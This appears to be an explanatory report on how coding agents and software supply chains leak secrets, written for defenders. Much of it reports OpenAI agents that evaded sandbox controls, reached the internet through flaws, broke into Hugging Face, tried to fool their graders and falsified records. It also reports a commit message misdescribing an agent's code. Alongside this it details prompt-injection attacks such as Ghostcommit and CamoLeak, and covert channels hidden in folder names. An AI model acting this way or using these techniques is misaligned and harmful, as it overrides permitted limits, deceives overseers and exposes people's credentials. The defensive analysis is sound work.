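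Attackers also have reasons to avoid a service like GitHub. GitHub can delete the repositories, and other criminals can read any unencrypted secrets in them. The first Shai-Hulud worm had both problems. ChainDrop encrypted the stolen data and sent it to the attackers' own server. For a coding agent's repository, however, GitHub is usually the one destination that has to stay open, so the three attacks of 2025 are more relevant than their share of the table suggests.

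### Did build and install scripts matter more than application code?

All nine attacks involved scripts or automated jobs. In Codecov and tj-actions, the malicious code was part of a CI job. In the four npm attacks since August 2025, it ran when somebody installed a package. The SolarWinds attackers inserted their backdoor into Orion during the build, and the XZ Utils attackers used a build script to add theirs to the finished program. The event-stream malware activated only during a Copay build.

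*An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Tan, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger collection. According to the labels on 16,223 malicious packages, 99.7% started their harmful activity during download or installation, and installation alone accounted for 96%. But these packages had all been caught already, and their behaviour was recorded in isolated tests. Malware that starts as soon as a tester installs it is easier to catch than malware that waits for one company's build, so the share among all malicious packages is probably lower.

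The final harm sometimes happened inside an application rather than a script. event-stream's malware stole keys from inside a wallet app, the SolarWinds backdoor ran inside Orion, and the XZ Utils backdoor would have run inside a login service. These three attacks went undiscovered for weeks or months, while each attack that ran at installation was noticed within about a day. Part of the difference must come from better monitoring in recent years, and worms attract attention by spreading. Still, outsiders have fewer chances to see malware that runs only inside a finished application.

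npm's restriction on installation scripts, introduced in July 2026, removes an easy way to start an attack on machines that use the new version. ChainDrop relied on such a script a month later, presumably reaching people who had older versions or had allowed the script to run. As more users upgrade, attackers have a stronger reason to put their code in the main program, as event-stream's attacker did in 2018. The booking company would then have to check the date fix itself as carefully as the files that build it.

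### Did anyone find these attacks by reading the code?

In the five oldest attacks, the first clue was something other than the malicious code. In four, people noticed odd behaviour: a warning, an unfamiliar phone, a slow login and an unexpected network connection. In the fifth, a Codecov customer noticed that two checksums didn't match. Schmid and colleagues also report that developers became suspicious of ctx, a Python package, because a new release had appeared although nobody had updated its repository for years.

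Reading code became important once people knew where to look. FireEye's analysts needed it to confirm the SolarWinds backdoor, and event-stream's users needed it to explain the warning. In several cases, ordinary review before release would have missed the malicious code because it was not in the repository. SolarWinds responded by building its software in three separate environments and comparing the results, a defence related to reproducible builds.

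The pattern is weaker for the recent npm attacks. The first public report of the TanStack attack already included a technical analysis of the malicious packages, and Socket called Linsley soon afterwards to confirm the attack. Linsley does not explain what first drew the researcher's attention. Security companies now examine new packages automatically, so inspecting a release's contents has probably become a more common way to find attacks, at least when the malware resembles earlier examples. The TanStack attackers had copied part of their malware from the tj-actions attack, which made it easier to recognise.

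None of these clues would help much in finding a password hidden in the wording of the date fix. The booking program would run normally and contact no new address. Its published version would also match its repository, because the hidden data would be in both.

### Where the history is a poor guide

Most of these attackers had a network connection when their code ran, so they could steal thousands of secrets at once, upload them in seconds, and had little reason to hide data in a commit. An agent in a sandbox without network access cannot upload data this way. SolarWinds found that the backdoor was useless on servers without internet access, which suggests that isolation works well against ordinary malware.

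Isolating a machine works less well if its output goes somewhere else. Building Copay's app on an offline machine would not have prevented the leak of wallet keys, because they were stolen on customers' devices. In the tj-actions case, the secrets leaked through a log that GitHub published as part of its normal service. A firewall that blocked every address except GitHub's would not have kept them out of the log, provided the malware did not need to download more code from elsewhere.

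The attackers also had to gain access first, by deceiving a maintainer, stealing a token or exploiting a weak CI job. A coding agent already has permission to propose changes. Many of the measures companies adopted after these attacks control who may publish a package, so they do little about an authorised agent whose change contains a secret.

The largest gap in the record is the attacks that nobody has discovered. People found the event-stream attack because of an outdated function, XZ Utils because of a short delay, and TanStack partly because of broken tests. More careful attackers might have avoided all three mistakes. SolarWinds' attackers completed their rehearsal more than a year before FireEye found them. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes MALFEX, a campaign that had published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023 and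 was still being reported in October 2026. Because the packages had so few downloads over three years, far fewer people could have noticed a problem than with event-stream or keyv.

Even victims who keep good records may see only part of an attack. Tan and colleagues staged seven supply-chain attacks in a test environment and collected eleven types of monitoring data. The best single source recorded less than 40% of the expected steps. Combining two complementary sources improved coverage by a factor of about 1.6 but still left gaps.

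A secret disguised in a commit would be harder to find than any of these attacks, because it doesn't need to run, spread or contact anyone. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that such a leak has never happened. But the known attacks also give no reason to think such leaks are common, because attackers who could simply upload what they stole had no need to disguise it.

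## What have hijacked coding agents leaked?

The attackers behind event-stream, SolarWinds and TanStack had to run their own code on other people's machines, but an attacker who targets a coding agent may only need the agent to read some text. The booking company's repository is public, so any stranger can open a pull request or an issue (a public bug report) and plant an instruction in it. If the agent reads the instruction and obeys it, which is called prompt injection, the stranger can use the agent's read and write access.

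Since 2025, researchers have used planted text to extract secrets from several widely used coding assistants. The assistants leaked the secrets through their normal outputs, such as answers, comments and commits. Almost all the public cases are demonstrations like these. The best documented real theft through a hijacked agent happened at Cline, a company that makes a coding agent.

### CamoLeak

GitHub Copilot Chat answers questions about code on GitHub's website. In June 2025, a researcher at the security company Legit Security found that hidden text in a pull request's description could control those answers. The company's *CamoLeak* explains that this affected any user who asked Copilot about the pull request.

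Copilot Chat has the same permissions as the person asking, so it can read that person's private repositories. An outsider could plant the text and wait for someone with access to ask a question. The researcher used this to get the description of an unpublished security flaw from a private project. In another test, Copilot searched a user's code for cloud keys and sent out the result.

The data leaked when the user's browser loaded images in Copilot's answer. To prevent such leaks, GitHub blocks images from outside sites unless they come through its own image server, which accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed. The researcher leaked data through this trusted server, much as the attack on Claude Cowork used an address that Anthropic had to allow.

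Legit Security rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. The researcher reported it through HackerOne, a service that handles such reports for companies. GitHub's fix, in place by 14 August, was to stop Copilot Chat from displaying images at all. Legit Security published its account in October.

Removing images took a minor feature away from users and closed the automatic route for leaking data, whatever the planted text said. But it does not by itself stop planted text from influencing an answer. It also does not block another version of the attack the researcher had demonstrated, in which data leaked only if the user clicked a link.

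### Comment and Control

In April 2026, security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack on three agents that run inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed changes for security flaws; Google's Gemini CLI Action, which runs Google's agent in CI jobs; and GitHub's own Copilot agent. Guan worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

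All three read text that outsiders can write, such as a pull request title or issue body, and ran on machines that held credentials. Malware normally contacts a "command and control" server to receive orders and deliver stolen data. Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, points out that GitHub could do both jobs here. The attacker posted the order on GitHub and later read the stolen credentials there.

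VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* reports that Claude Code leaked credentials in a pull request comment, Gemini CLI in an issue comment, and Copilot in a Git commit. The commit contained a GitHub token and several Copilot tokens. Copilot's agent needs access to GitHub to work, so blocking other addresses could not have stopped that leak.

Most of the stolen credentials were ones the products needed to run, such as the key for paid access to the model. A company could therefore remove its database password from the machine and still lose a valuable credential. The remedy is to have a trusted component hold these credentials and make the connection for the agent, so that the agent never has them.

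According to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, GitHub's ordinary trigger offered some protection because it withholds secrets from forks. But agents need one of those secrets, their model key, to work, so many projects used the more privileged trigger instead. GitHub later restricted that trigger, but the restriction concerns pull requests and would not cover the attacks on the Gemini and Copilot agents, which came through issues.

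The vendors accepted the reports and paid Guan for them: $100 from Anthropic, $1,337 from Google and $500 from GitHub. Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public ID that lets users look up a known flaw. Guan objected that some users were still running vulnerable versions and had no way of knowing it.

One rating put the danger of the attack on Anthropic's tool at 9.4 out of 10, while OffSeq's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* rated the overall impact as medium. OffSeq knew of no real attack that had used the method.

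In July, the company Noma Security demonstrated a similar attack, called GitLost. It planted instructions in public issues that made agents in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a newer product for running agents in CI, post data from private repositories as public comments. Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, reports that the attacker didn't need an account with special access and that nobody had confirmed a real theft. The attack depended on the agent having permission to read every repository in the organisation. An agent that answers strangers in a public repository rarely needs that much access, and one limited to the public repository would have had no private data to post.

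### Ghostcommit

In the demonstration closest to the booking company's problem, a coding agent wrote a project's passwords and keys into the project's code. Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City disclosed the attack, which they called Ghostcommit, on 11 July 2026, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*.

The planted instructions entered the repository in an ordinary-looking pull request. Later, a developer asked an agent to do a routine task. The agent completed it but also read the project's settings file and wrote the contents into the code in disguised form. An attacker could then collect them from the public commit. Human review, automated review and secret scanning all missed the leak.

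CamoLeak needed a browser to load images. Ghostcommit needs only a commit, so cutting off the agent's network access would not have prevented it.

The researchers tried the attack in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, in Google's similar product Antigravity, and in Anthropic's Claude Code. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that the same model, Claude Sonnet, leaked the secrets in Cursor and Antigravity but refused in Claude Code, where it replied that taking secrets out was inappropriate. Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tested. NSFOCUS adds that Cursor and Antigravity leaked the secrets with several models.

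Malwarebytes concludes that the harness mattered more than the model. The results for Claude Sonnet support this, since only the harness changed. They don't show which part of the harness made the difference, because harnesses differ in the instructions they give the model, the files they load and the actions they permit. The refusals also don't guarantee safety, since one of the products that leaked credentials in April, Claude Code Security Review, is built on Claude Code.

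Chattopadhyay and Ediga also examined 6,480 pull requests from the previous 90 days in 300 of the most active public repositories. Of the merged pull requests, 73% reached the main branch without substantive review by a person or a bot.

The 73% figure may include changes that a maintainer read and merged without comment, and busy projects merge many routine changes from trusted members. A stranger's first pull request probably gets more attention than average, so 73% is not the chance that a planted instruction would get through. The figure may be a better guide to the second half of the attack, when a trusted developer's agent commits the secrets during ordinary work, because people are most likely to approve that kind of change without close review.

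### How often do such attacks succeed?

Researchers publish attacks that worked but seldom say how many attempts failed. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often such attacks succeeded in a controlled experiment. They took 20 real projects in Python, JavaScript, C and Java and added code to each that would send a fake secret to a test server. They asked Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to install and build the project, run its tests, fix a bug or add a feature.

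The researchers worded each request in four ways. They also varied the agent's standing instructions: none, ordinary advice on working productively, or the same advice with security rules added. With two versions of the attack, this made 1,920 runs. They counted an attack as successful if the secret reached the server. They used another language model to check the record of each run for whether the agent had warned the user or refused.

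In this experiment, the agent only had to run the planted code while doing what the user had asked, without obeying any planted instruction. The code also had to connect to the server, so a sandbox with no network access would have prevented every theft. The results therefore describe the risk of working in a poisoned project with network access, and can't be used to estimate the risk of hidden data in commits.

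| Task | Attacks that succeeded | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 41.1–50.0% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 21.2–28.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 11.9–18.2% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 6.4–11.5% |

Asking an agent to run the tests was about five times as dangerous as asking it to fix a bug. The paper gives the largest difference as 4.5 times, which does not match its own percentages. An agent fixing a bug reads and edits selected files and may never run the planted code, whereas running the tests in effect means running that code.

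In a closer comparison of two tasks, the agent also raised alerts less often when running tests (8.2% of runs) than when installing a project (30.9%). It had usually opened the planted file in both cases. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the agent treats a configuration file as something to inspect and a test file as something to run. In one pair of runs on the same project, the agent spotted a suspicious installation script and warned the user. But when asked to run the tests, it read the planted code without remarking on it and kept rerunning the tests until they worked.

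Reading the planted file did help agents resist the attack during installation. The attack succeeded in 26.4% of runs in which the agent had opened the file. The paper's other figures imply a rate of about 50% when it had not.

Security rules made the agent warn users more often but did not clearly reduce the number of thefts. The warning often came after the code had run. A harness could help by stopping the agent as soon as it gives a warning, but only if the warning comes before the code runs.

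Zhu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode harness, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Running tests had the highest success rate and the lowest alert rate in all four combinations. Codex was the most vulnerable with either model, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant. This agrees with the Ghostcommit results, but here the model changed along with the harness, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

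### Does it matter how the user words the request?

Zhu and colleagues focused mainly on the user's side of these attacks. They collected 635 usable prompts from screenshots posted on social media, sorted them into 15 styles and chose three to compare with a plain, complete request. The three styles were chatty and vague, very short and indirect, and hasty and full of typing errors.

The attack succeeded in 24.2% of runs with the plain request, 20.6% with the chatty one, 19.4% with the short one and 26.2% with the hasty one. After controlling for the task and standing instructions, only the short style differed reliably from the plain one, reducing the odds of a successful attack by 29% (confidence interval 2% to 49%). Hasty requests seemed to lower the alert rate from 11.8% to 8.1%, but the difference could be due to chance.

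The paper explains the effect of short requests in two incompatible ways. In one passage, the agent explores the project more thoroughly because the request gives it so little information, and it finds the planted files as a result. In another, the agent does less work. The evidence favours the second explanation. Short requests did not produce more alerts, and in the example the paper examines, the agent made 37 tool calls instead of 52, ran two test commands instead of six, and stopped before it reached the planted code.

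Even this effect may be weaker than it looks. The researchers picked the three styles that had differed most from the plain request in a trial on part of the same benchmark, which makes a chance difference in the main experiment more likely. They also ran each combination only once per project and version of the attack. The choice of task mattered far more than the wording of the prompt, and a developer would gain little by writing worse prompts, since any added safety would come mainly from the agent leaving some of the work undone.

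### Cline: a theft that followed a demonstration

Cline used an AI agent in its CI service to sort GitHub issues. Security researcher Adnan Khan found that a stranger could hijack this agent by opening an issue. The attacker could then use a shared cache, like the one in the TanStack attack, to reach the separate job that published Cline's software. Khan reported the problem in January 2026 and published it on 9 February, and Cline then quickly removed the vulnerable automation.

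On 17 February, somebody used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program on npm. Cline had tried to replace its credentials after Khan's disclosure, but this token still worked. The unauthorised version installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the computers of people who updated. The release was available for about eight hours and had roughly 4,000 downloads.

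OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but the attacker could have done much more damage by using the same token to publish a credential stealer. The attacker used the agent to get into the build system, where code running in another job took the token, so nothing had to be hidden in a commit, unlike in Ghostcommit.

The August 2025 attack on Nx also used AI coding tools, but only after the attackers' own program was running on the victims' machines. Public reports describe successful tests of CamoLeak, Comment and Control, Ghostcommit and GitLost, but no confirmed thefts.

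That may change. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for planting instructions where AI agents would read them. A theft like Ghostcommit would also be hard to trace, because a company that found an intruder using its database password might never connect the intrusion to an ordinary-looking commit.

### Who is responsible?

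Researchers and vendors disagree about whether a hijacked agent is evidence of a faulty product or a careless user. This matters because vendors fix and announce product flaws but usually only document the risks of careless use.

Vendors can argue that no version of these products will be immune, because a language model receives the user's request and a stranger's text in the same prompt and has no reliable way to keep them apart. The user, however, decides which secrets are on the machine, which repositories the agent can read and whether a person has to approve its actions. In Comment and Control, projects had given an agent both strangers' text and valuable credentials. OODA Loop points out that at least one vendor had foreseen the problem in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic also warns in its instructions for Claude Code Security Review that the tool is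 not hardened against prompt injection and should review only pull requests that the user trusts.

That warning is awkward for a security tool, since untrusted pull requests are the ones that most need a security review. The users in these cases were mostly using the products as intended. The person who asked Copilot Chat to explain a pull request made no mistake and couldn't have seen the planted text. Only GitHub could fix that flaw, and it did. The Ghostcommit tests are further evidence against blaming only users. The same model, given the same planted instructions, leaked secrets in two products and refused in a third, so vendors evidently have some control over the outcome.

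The case for user responsibility is strongest in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, where the user downloads a stranger's project and lets the agent run anything without approval. A developer who ran the same tests by hand would have run the same malicious code, probably without any warning. But people use agents partly to avoid reading the files themselves, and a harness could block network access by default when it runs an unfamiliar project's tests.

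Guan's complaint holds regardless of who is to blame. Many projects pin each tool to an exact version, as security advice recommends after attacks like the one on tj-actions. When a vendor improves a tool without announcing why, those projects stay on the old version, and vulnerability scanners have no CVE to look up.

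## Do agents leak data without an attacker?

Coding agents also leak data when nobody has hijacked them, and most of the known cases are accidents. Developers committed passwords by mistake long before they had agents. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets in GitHub's public commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before. GitGuardian sells tools that find such secrets, so it benefits from a large total, but it removed likely false alarms and repositories with abnormal leak rates before counting.

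### How often do AI-assisted commits expose secrets?

GitGuardian found that commits whose message lists Anthropic's Claude Code as a co-author leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2% in 2025, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. Both figures seem to be secrets per hundred commits, since 28.65 million secrets is about 1.5% of the year's 1.94 billion commits.

The 1.5% comparison rate covers every public commit, although GitGuardian sometimes calls this group "human-only". Excluding Claude Code's commits would barely change the rate, because they made up only 0.4% of the total. But the group also includes commits written with other AI tools, and nobody can identify all of them, so the rate for purely human work is unknown.

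Claude Code's leak rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the baseline, and fell to 13 per 1,000 by December, level with other commits. GitGuardian notes that the fall coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, and suggests that either the model or the way people used it had improved.

The average for the year, 3.2%, is higher than the worst month, 3.1%, even though December, with roughly a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits, had a low rate. GitGuardian must have calculated the two figures differently. Both are above the 2025 baseline, but "twice as high" is only a rough estimate and a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

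For much of the year, Claude Code's commits also had about twice as many lines as the average commit, so the number of leaked secrets per line was probably similar. Its users may have differed from other developers. Many were probably building programs that call AI services, which need keys, and eight of the ten fastest-growing types of leaked secret belonged to such services. The study therefore can't show that the same developer would have leaked less without the agent. GitGuardian itself cautions that people still decide what to accept and push, and can ignore an agent's warnings.

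An agent has many chances to come across a secret. GitGuardian analysed the data that the second Shai-Hulud worm stole from 6,943 machines and found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including settings files, build outputs and tool caches. If the booking company moved its settings file out of the agent's reach, the agent might still be able to read several other copies of the database password. Leaked secrets also tend to keep working. More than 64% of those GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 were still valid in January 2026.

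### Passwords in approved commands

Suppose the booking company's developer asks Claude Code to check how the database stores dates. The agent proposes a command that contains the database password and asks for permission to run it. If the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", the harness saves the whole command, including the password, in a settings file in the project folder. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that this file often ends up in the repository.

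The security company Apiiro reported in November 2026 that it had found 2,539 real secrets exposed in 1,994 public repositories as a result. According to InternetUA's *Claude Code допоміг злити на GitHub 31 тисячу паролів і ключів* (2026), about 104,000 copies of the settings file were public, and 1,122 of them contained real secrets. The rest of Apiiro's total came from other files and from the repositories' histories. GitGuardian, which evidently counted differently, found 31,088 secrets in 23,276 repositories, and 5,343 of the secrets still worked when it found them.

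The risk grows as developers approve more commands. Apiiro found a real secret in one in ten settings files larger than 8 kilobytes, compared with fewer than one in 500 files smaller than 500 bytes.

A better model would not solve this problem, because the harness writes the file. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with recent Claude models. Of the 16 coding agents it examined, only Claude Code saved the full command in the project by default. The agent had asked a person to approve the command, as security advice recommends, but the harness then saved the approved command with the secrets in it. In 263 repositories, the agent or its GitHub automation committed the secrets. In the others, a person presumably committed the file without noticing what was in it.

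The same file can leak from a company's private repository if the company publishes a package. In *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys*, the security company Lakera describes searching npm for the file. Lakera found it in 428 of roughly 46,500 packages, and 30 of those 428 exposed working credentials, according to bdtechtalks' *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*.

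Anthropic's documentation advises developers not to commit the file, but Claude Code does not add it to the repository's own list of ignored files. According to InternetUA, users pointed out the problem in August 2025, and many of their reports ended without a fix. Boris Cherny, who leads the tool's development, has said that the team is considering built-in secret scanning and changes to how permissions work. For now, developers can tell Git to ignore the file. Anyone who has already committed a password this way has to replace it, because deleting the file leaves the password in the project's history.

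### An assistant that read every setting

An agent can also disclose passwords because it reads more than it needs. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a case that began with a routine code review. A coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all of the computer's environment variables, the settings that an operating system passes to programs. It leaked live passwords, including production passwords, and tokens for human resources systems. It had also read entire configuration files repeatedly over ten sessions.

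The assistant admitted the leak, but a language model's account of its own actions needs checking against a log. Udinmwen attributes the repetition partly to agents having no lasting memory, so a warning in one session may not affect the next. A tool that returned only the setting the assistant needed would have protected the other passwords without relying on the assistant's memory. Whatever a command prints also reaches the company that runs the model, so keeping passwords out of commits is not enough here.

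### OpenAI's package store becomes a message board

In OpenAI's 2026 incident, the agents passed information to one another on purpose, without an outsider telling them to. OpenAI was training and testing models in sandboxes, many without direct internet access. The agents could still install software from a package store, an internal server that supplied copies of public packages, and many of them shared one login to it.

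According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run left the first message on 12 May. It needed a protein database file that it could not reach, so it left a file in the package store asking other agents to upload the database if they had it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. The agents created this first message board using the login OpenAI had given them for installing packages, so they did not have to break into anything.

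By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet through a flaw in the store's software, partly by using information from the board. In late June, another flaw gave agents administrator access to the store. OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July, withdrew the shared login and restricted the requests agents could make.

OpenAI had restricted one storage channel, but on 8 July, two days after the rebuilt store went into service, agents started a new message board in the same store by writing messages in folder names. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that this required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages.

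Agents also regained internet access that day, again through the store. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they expected to find material related to their tests. They used credentials that other people had exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems. One agent found 14 working credentials in a public dataset, so accidental leaks helped make the break-in possible.

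### What OpenAI noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw forbidden internet access | None reported |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to a test and found the message board; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | The package store failed after heavy use by agents | OpenAI took it offline, found the administrator access and rebuilt the store; tests resumed on 7 July |
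| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity by accounts linked to the store | OpenAI stopped the test runs and found evidence on 20 July linking its agents to the break-in |

The June alert was the best opportunity to prevent the attack. Responders already knew that agents were using the store as a message board, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face and 22 days before OpenAI stopped the tests. After the July outage, OpenAI repaired the server and revoked the stolen access, but the leaders of incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI therefore restarted the tests with a repaired store and agents that had already learned to use it for messages.

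OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' likely involvement on 20 July and announced the incident publicly the next day. By 23 July it had shut down nearly all work with the family of research models mainly responsible, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. It acknowledges that some of the earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

### What the outside investigators found

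Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI let them examine the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released publicly.

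A folder name has room for only a short piece of text, but a sender can use many of them. The agents split about 6,000 files into pieces and spread them over more than a million folder names. Few people had reason to read the folder list of a package store, so the names attracted less attention than new folders in a pull request would have.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly trying to deceive the program that scored their tests. In their view, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, since many were already convinced that their task had no solution. OpenAI describes the motive slightly differently, as a search for solutions online.

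Some agents also experimented with falsifying the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, and all the entries were small, obvious tests. OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received. A company can rely on a session log to check a commit only if the agent can't change the log.

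The investigation had several limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied a period the company chose, from 26 June to 13 July. Almost all of their transcripts dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine the first messages in May, the agents' later activity in OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of the company's response. They had to request data from OpenAI, could not test the main model themselves, and agreed to let OpenAI remove confidential information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

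Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, to analyse them. The model made mistakes that the researchers took some time to notice, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. The message count comes from the store's own records, so it is probably more reliable than the account of the agents' motives, which depends more on the model's summaries.

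### How close was this to a hidden leak?

The incident shows that agents will communicate through a shared service built for something else, even if nobody tells them to. A company that lists every way out of a sandbox should therefore include each place where one agent can write and another can read. Wijk and colleagues add that people have reported similar message boards among other companies' agents, so the behaviour is not unique to OpenAI's.

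The message board carried messages between agents inside OpenAI, so it did not itself leak data to the outside world. Anyone who opened the right list could read much of the text. The agents reached the internet through software flaws, which is a different problem from data leaving through permitted output.

Private data left Hugging Face, some of it in commits. One agent committed rows from a private dataset to a public one, and another uploaded an encrypted copy of a private archive. But these agents already had internet access and were using public datasets as storage. Neither report describes an agent that hid a secret in an ordinary code change to get it past review.

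The nearest example is a draft pull request that an agent opened in one of Hugging Face's private repositories, using stolen credentials. Wijk and colleagues report that its commit message described the change inaccurately and made it sound harmless. The code ran on a CI machine and contacted an outside address, and the pull request was closed without being merged. The agent disguised the purpose of its code, as the attackers did in earlier supply-chain cases, but did not hide data in the code.

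### Why did the agents do it?

OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to impossible tasks. The tests asked agents to attack a program through one particular weakness, and some of those weaknesses cannot be used that way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had not been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model has solved may still be possible, but the test's creators also estimate that 30% to 40% are not.

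OpenAI had trained the research model to keep working on difficult problems. This persistence made matters worse, because agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to find and join the message board. The company had also trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes this led them to look for other ways to cooperate when the tool was unavailable.

Training had rewarded some of the same behaviour. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar shortcuts more likely. OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that unauthorised messages stayed about equally common throughout, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, increased sharply.

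A critic can reply that the real cause was poor isolation, and that a company should expect persistent agents to try everything within reach. This fits GitLab's warning that an agent's sandbox is only as secure as its network access. Wijk and colleagues point out that the package store does not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could see one another's downloads even before they began exchanging messages. OpenAI partly agrees, conceding in its report that blocking direct internet access was not enough while agents could still reach shared services.

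Poor isolation made the messages possible, while the impossible tasks and the training help explain why some agents sent them and most did not. Isolation is the better place to start, because it works whatever the agent's motive. The booking company could easily give each agent its own read-only set of packages. But it can't isolate the commit that way, because other people have to read it, so the agent's behaviour matters more there.

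As in the Ghostcommit tests, the harness made a large difference. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and harness that Codex customers use, and their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. However, OpenAI was testing its own product against a failure it had already studied.

### What OpenAI changed

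OpenAI removed the package store from the research sandboxes. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines, which isolate it more strictly from the host computer, and must have two independent layers of network controls. The company is also restricting outbound connections across its research systems, including indirect routes through shared services. Agents in high-risk tests may use only a controlled service that supplies stored copies of web pages, and only when a task requires it.

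OpenAI is also extending automated monitoring of its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, and aims to cover every model that has access to tools. The company wants staff to receive an alert within 30 minutes of a worrying action. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. This rule would probably have stopped the test that caused the June alert. OpenAI is also building tools to halt tests across the whole company and setting up a procedure for reporting misbehaviour by models to the right teams.

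OpenAI is expanding its checks for unsafe shortcuts during training and teaching models to be more careful with messages from unverified sources. It has also set thresholds for intervening when a model misbehaves during training.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about their plans to cheat. But OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and the monitoring would be less useful against an agent whose written reasoning didn't reveal what it was doing.

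## What can static analysis detect?

If an agent's written reasoning shows no sign of a leak, the booking company can still examine the code. Static analysis means examining code without running it, so the code can't steal anything during the check. A colleague who reads a pull request does this informally, and automated tools can do it for a whole repository. The tools work best on code that will leak data when it runs later, like the crash reporter, and on secrets in a recognisable form. They are unlikely to detect a password that an agent has hidden in the way it wrote the date fix.

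### Tracing a secret through a program

Taint analysis follows sensitive data through a program to find out whether it can reach a place where other people can see it. Suppose the agent adds four lines to the booking program while looking for a connection problem:

```
password = settings["db_password"]
address = "bookings:" + password + "@db.example"
message = "Connecting to " + address
log.write(message)
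```

Developers write lines like these for honest reasons, but anyone who can read the log can now read the password.

The analysis begins with a list of *sources*, the places where sensitive data enters the program. The password setting is a source, so the tool marks the variable `password` as tainted. During *propagation*, the tool also marks anything calculated from tainted data, so the mark spreads to `address` and then to `message`. The tool also has a list of *sinks*, the places where data becomes visible to others, such as a log. When tainted data reaches a sink, the tool raises an alert and shows the path from the first line to the last. A *sanitizer* is an operation that makes the data safe and removes the mark. If the program replaced the password with asterisks before building the message, the tool would not raise an alert.

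Real programs spread these steps over many files, so the tool has to trace which functions call which. It also needs a description of what each outside library does with the data it receives. The tool can miss a real leak if it overlooks a connection, and it raises a false alarm if it includes one that never occurs in practice.

CodeQL, GitHub's analysis tool, has a ready-made check for code that logs sensitive information in clear text. For Python, GitHub's *Module CleartextLoggingCustomizations* supplies default sources, sinks and sanitizers, and users can add their own. The equivalent JavaScript check, described in GitHub's *Clear-text logging of sensitive information*, has a severity score of 7.5, and GitHub rates its precision as high.

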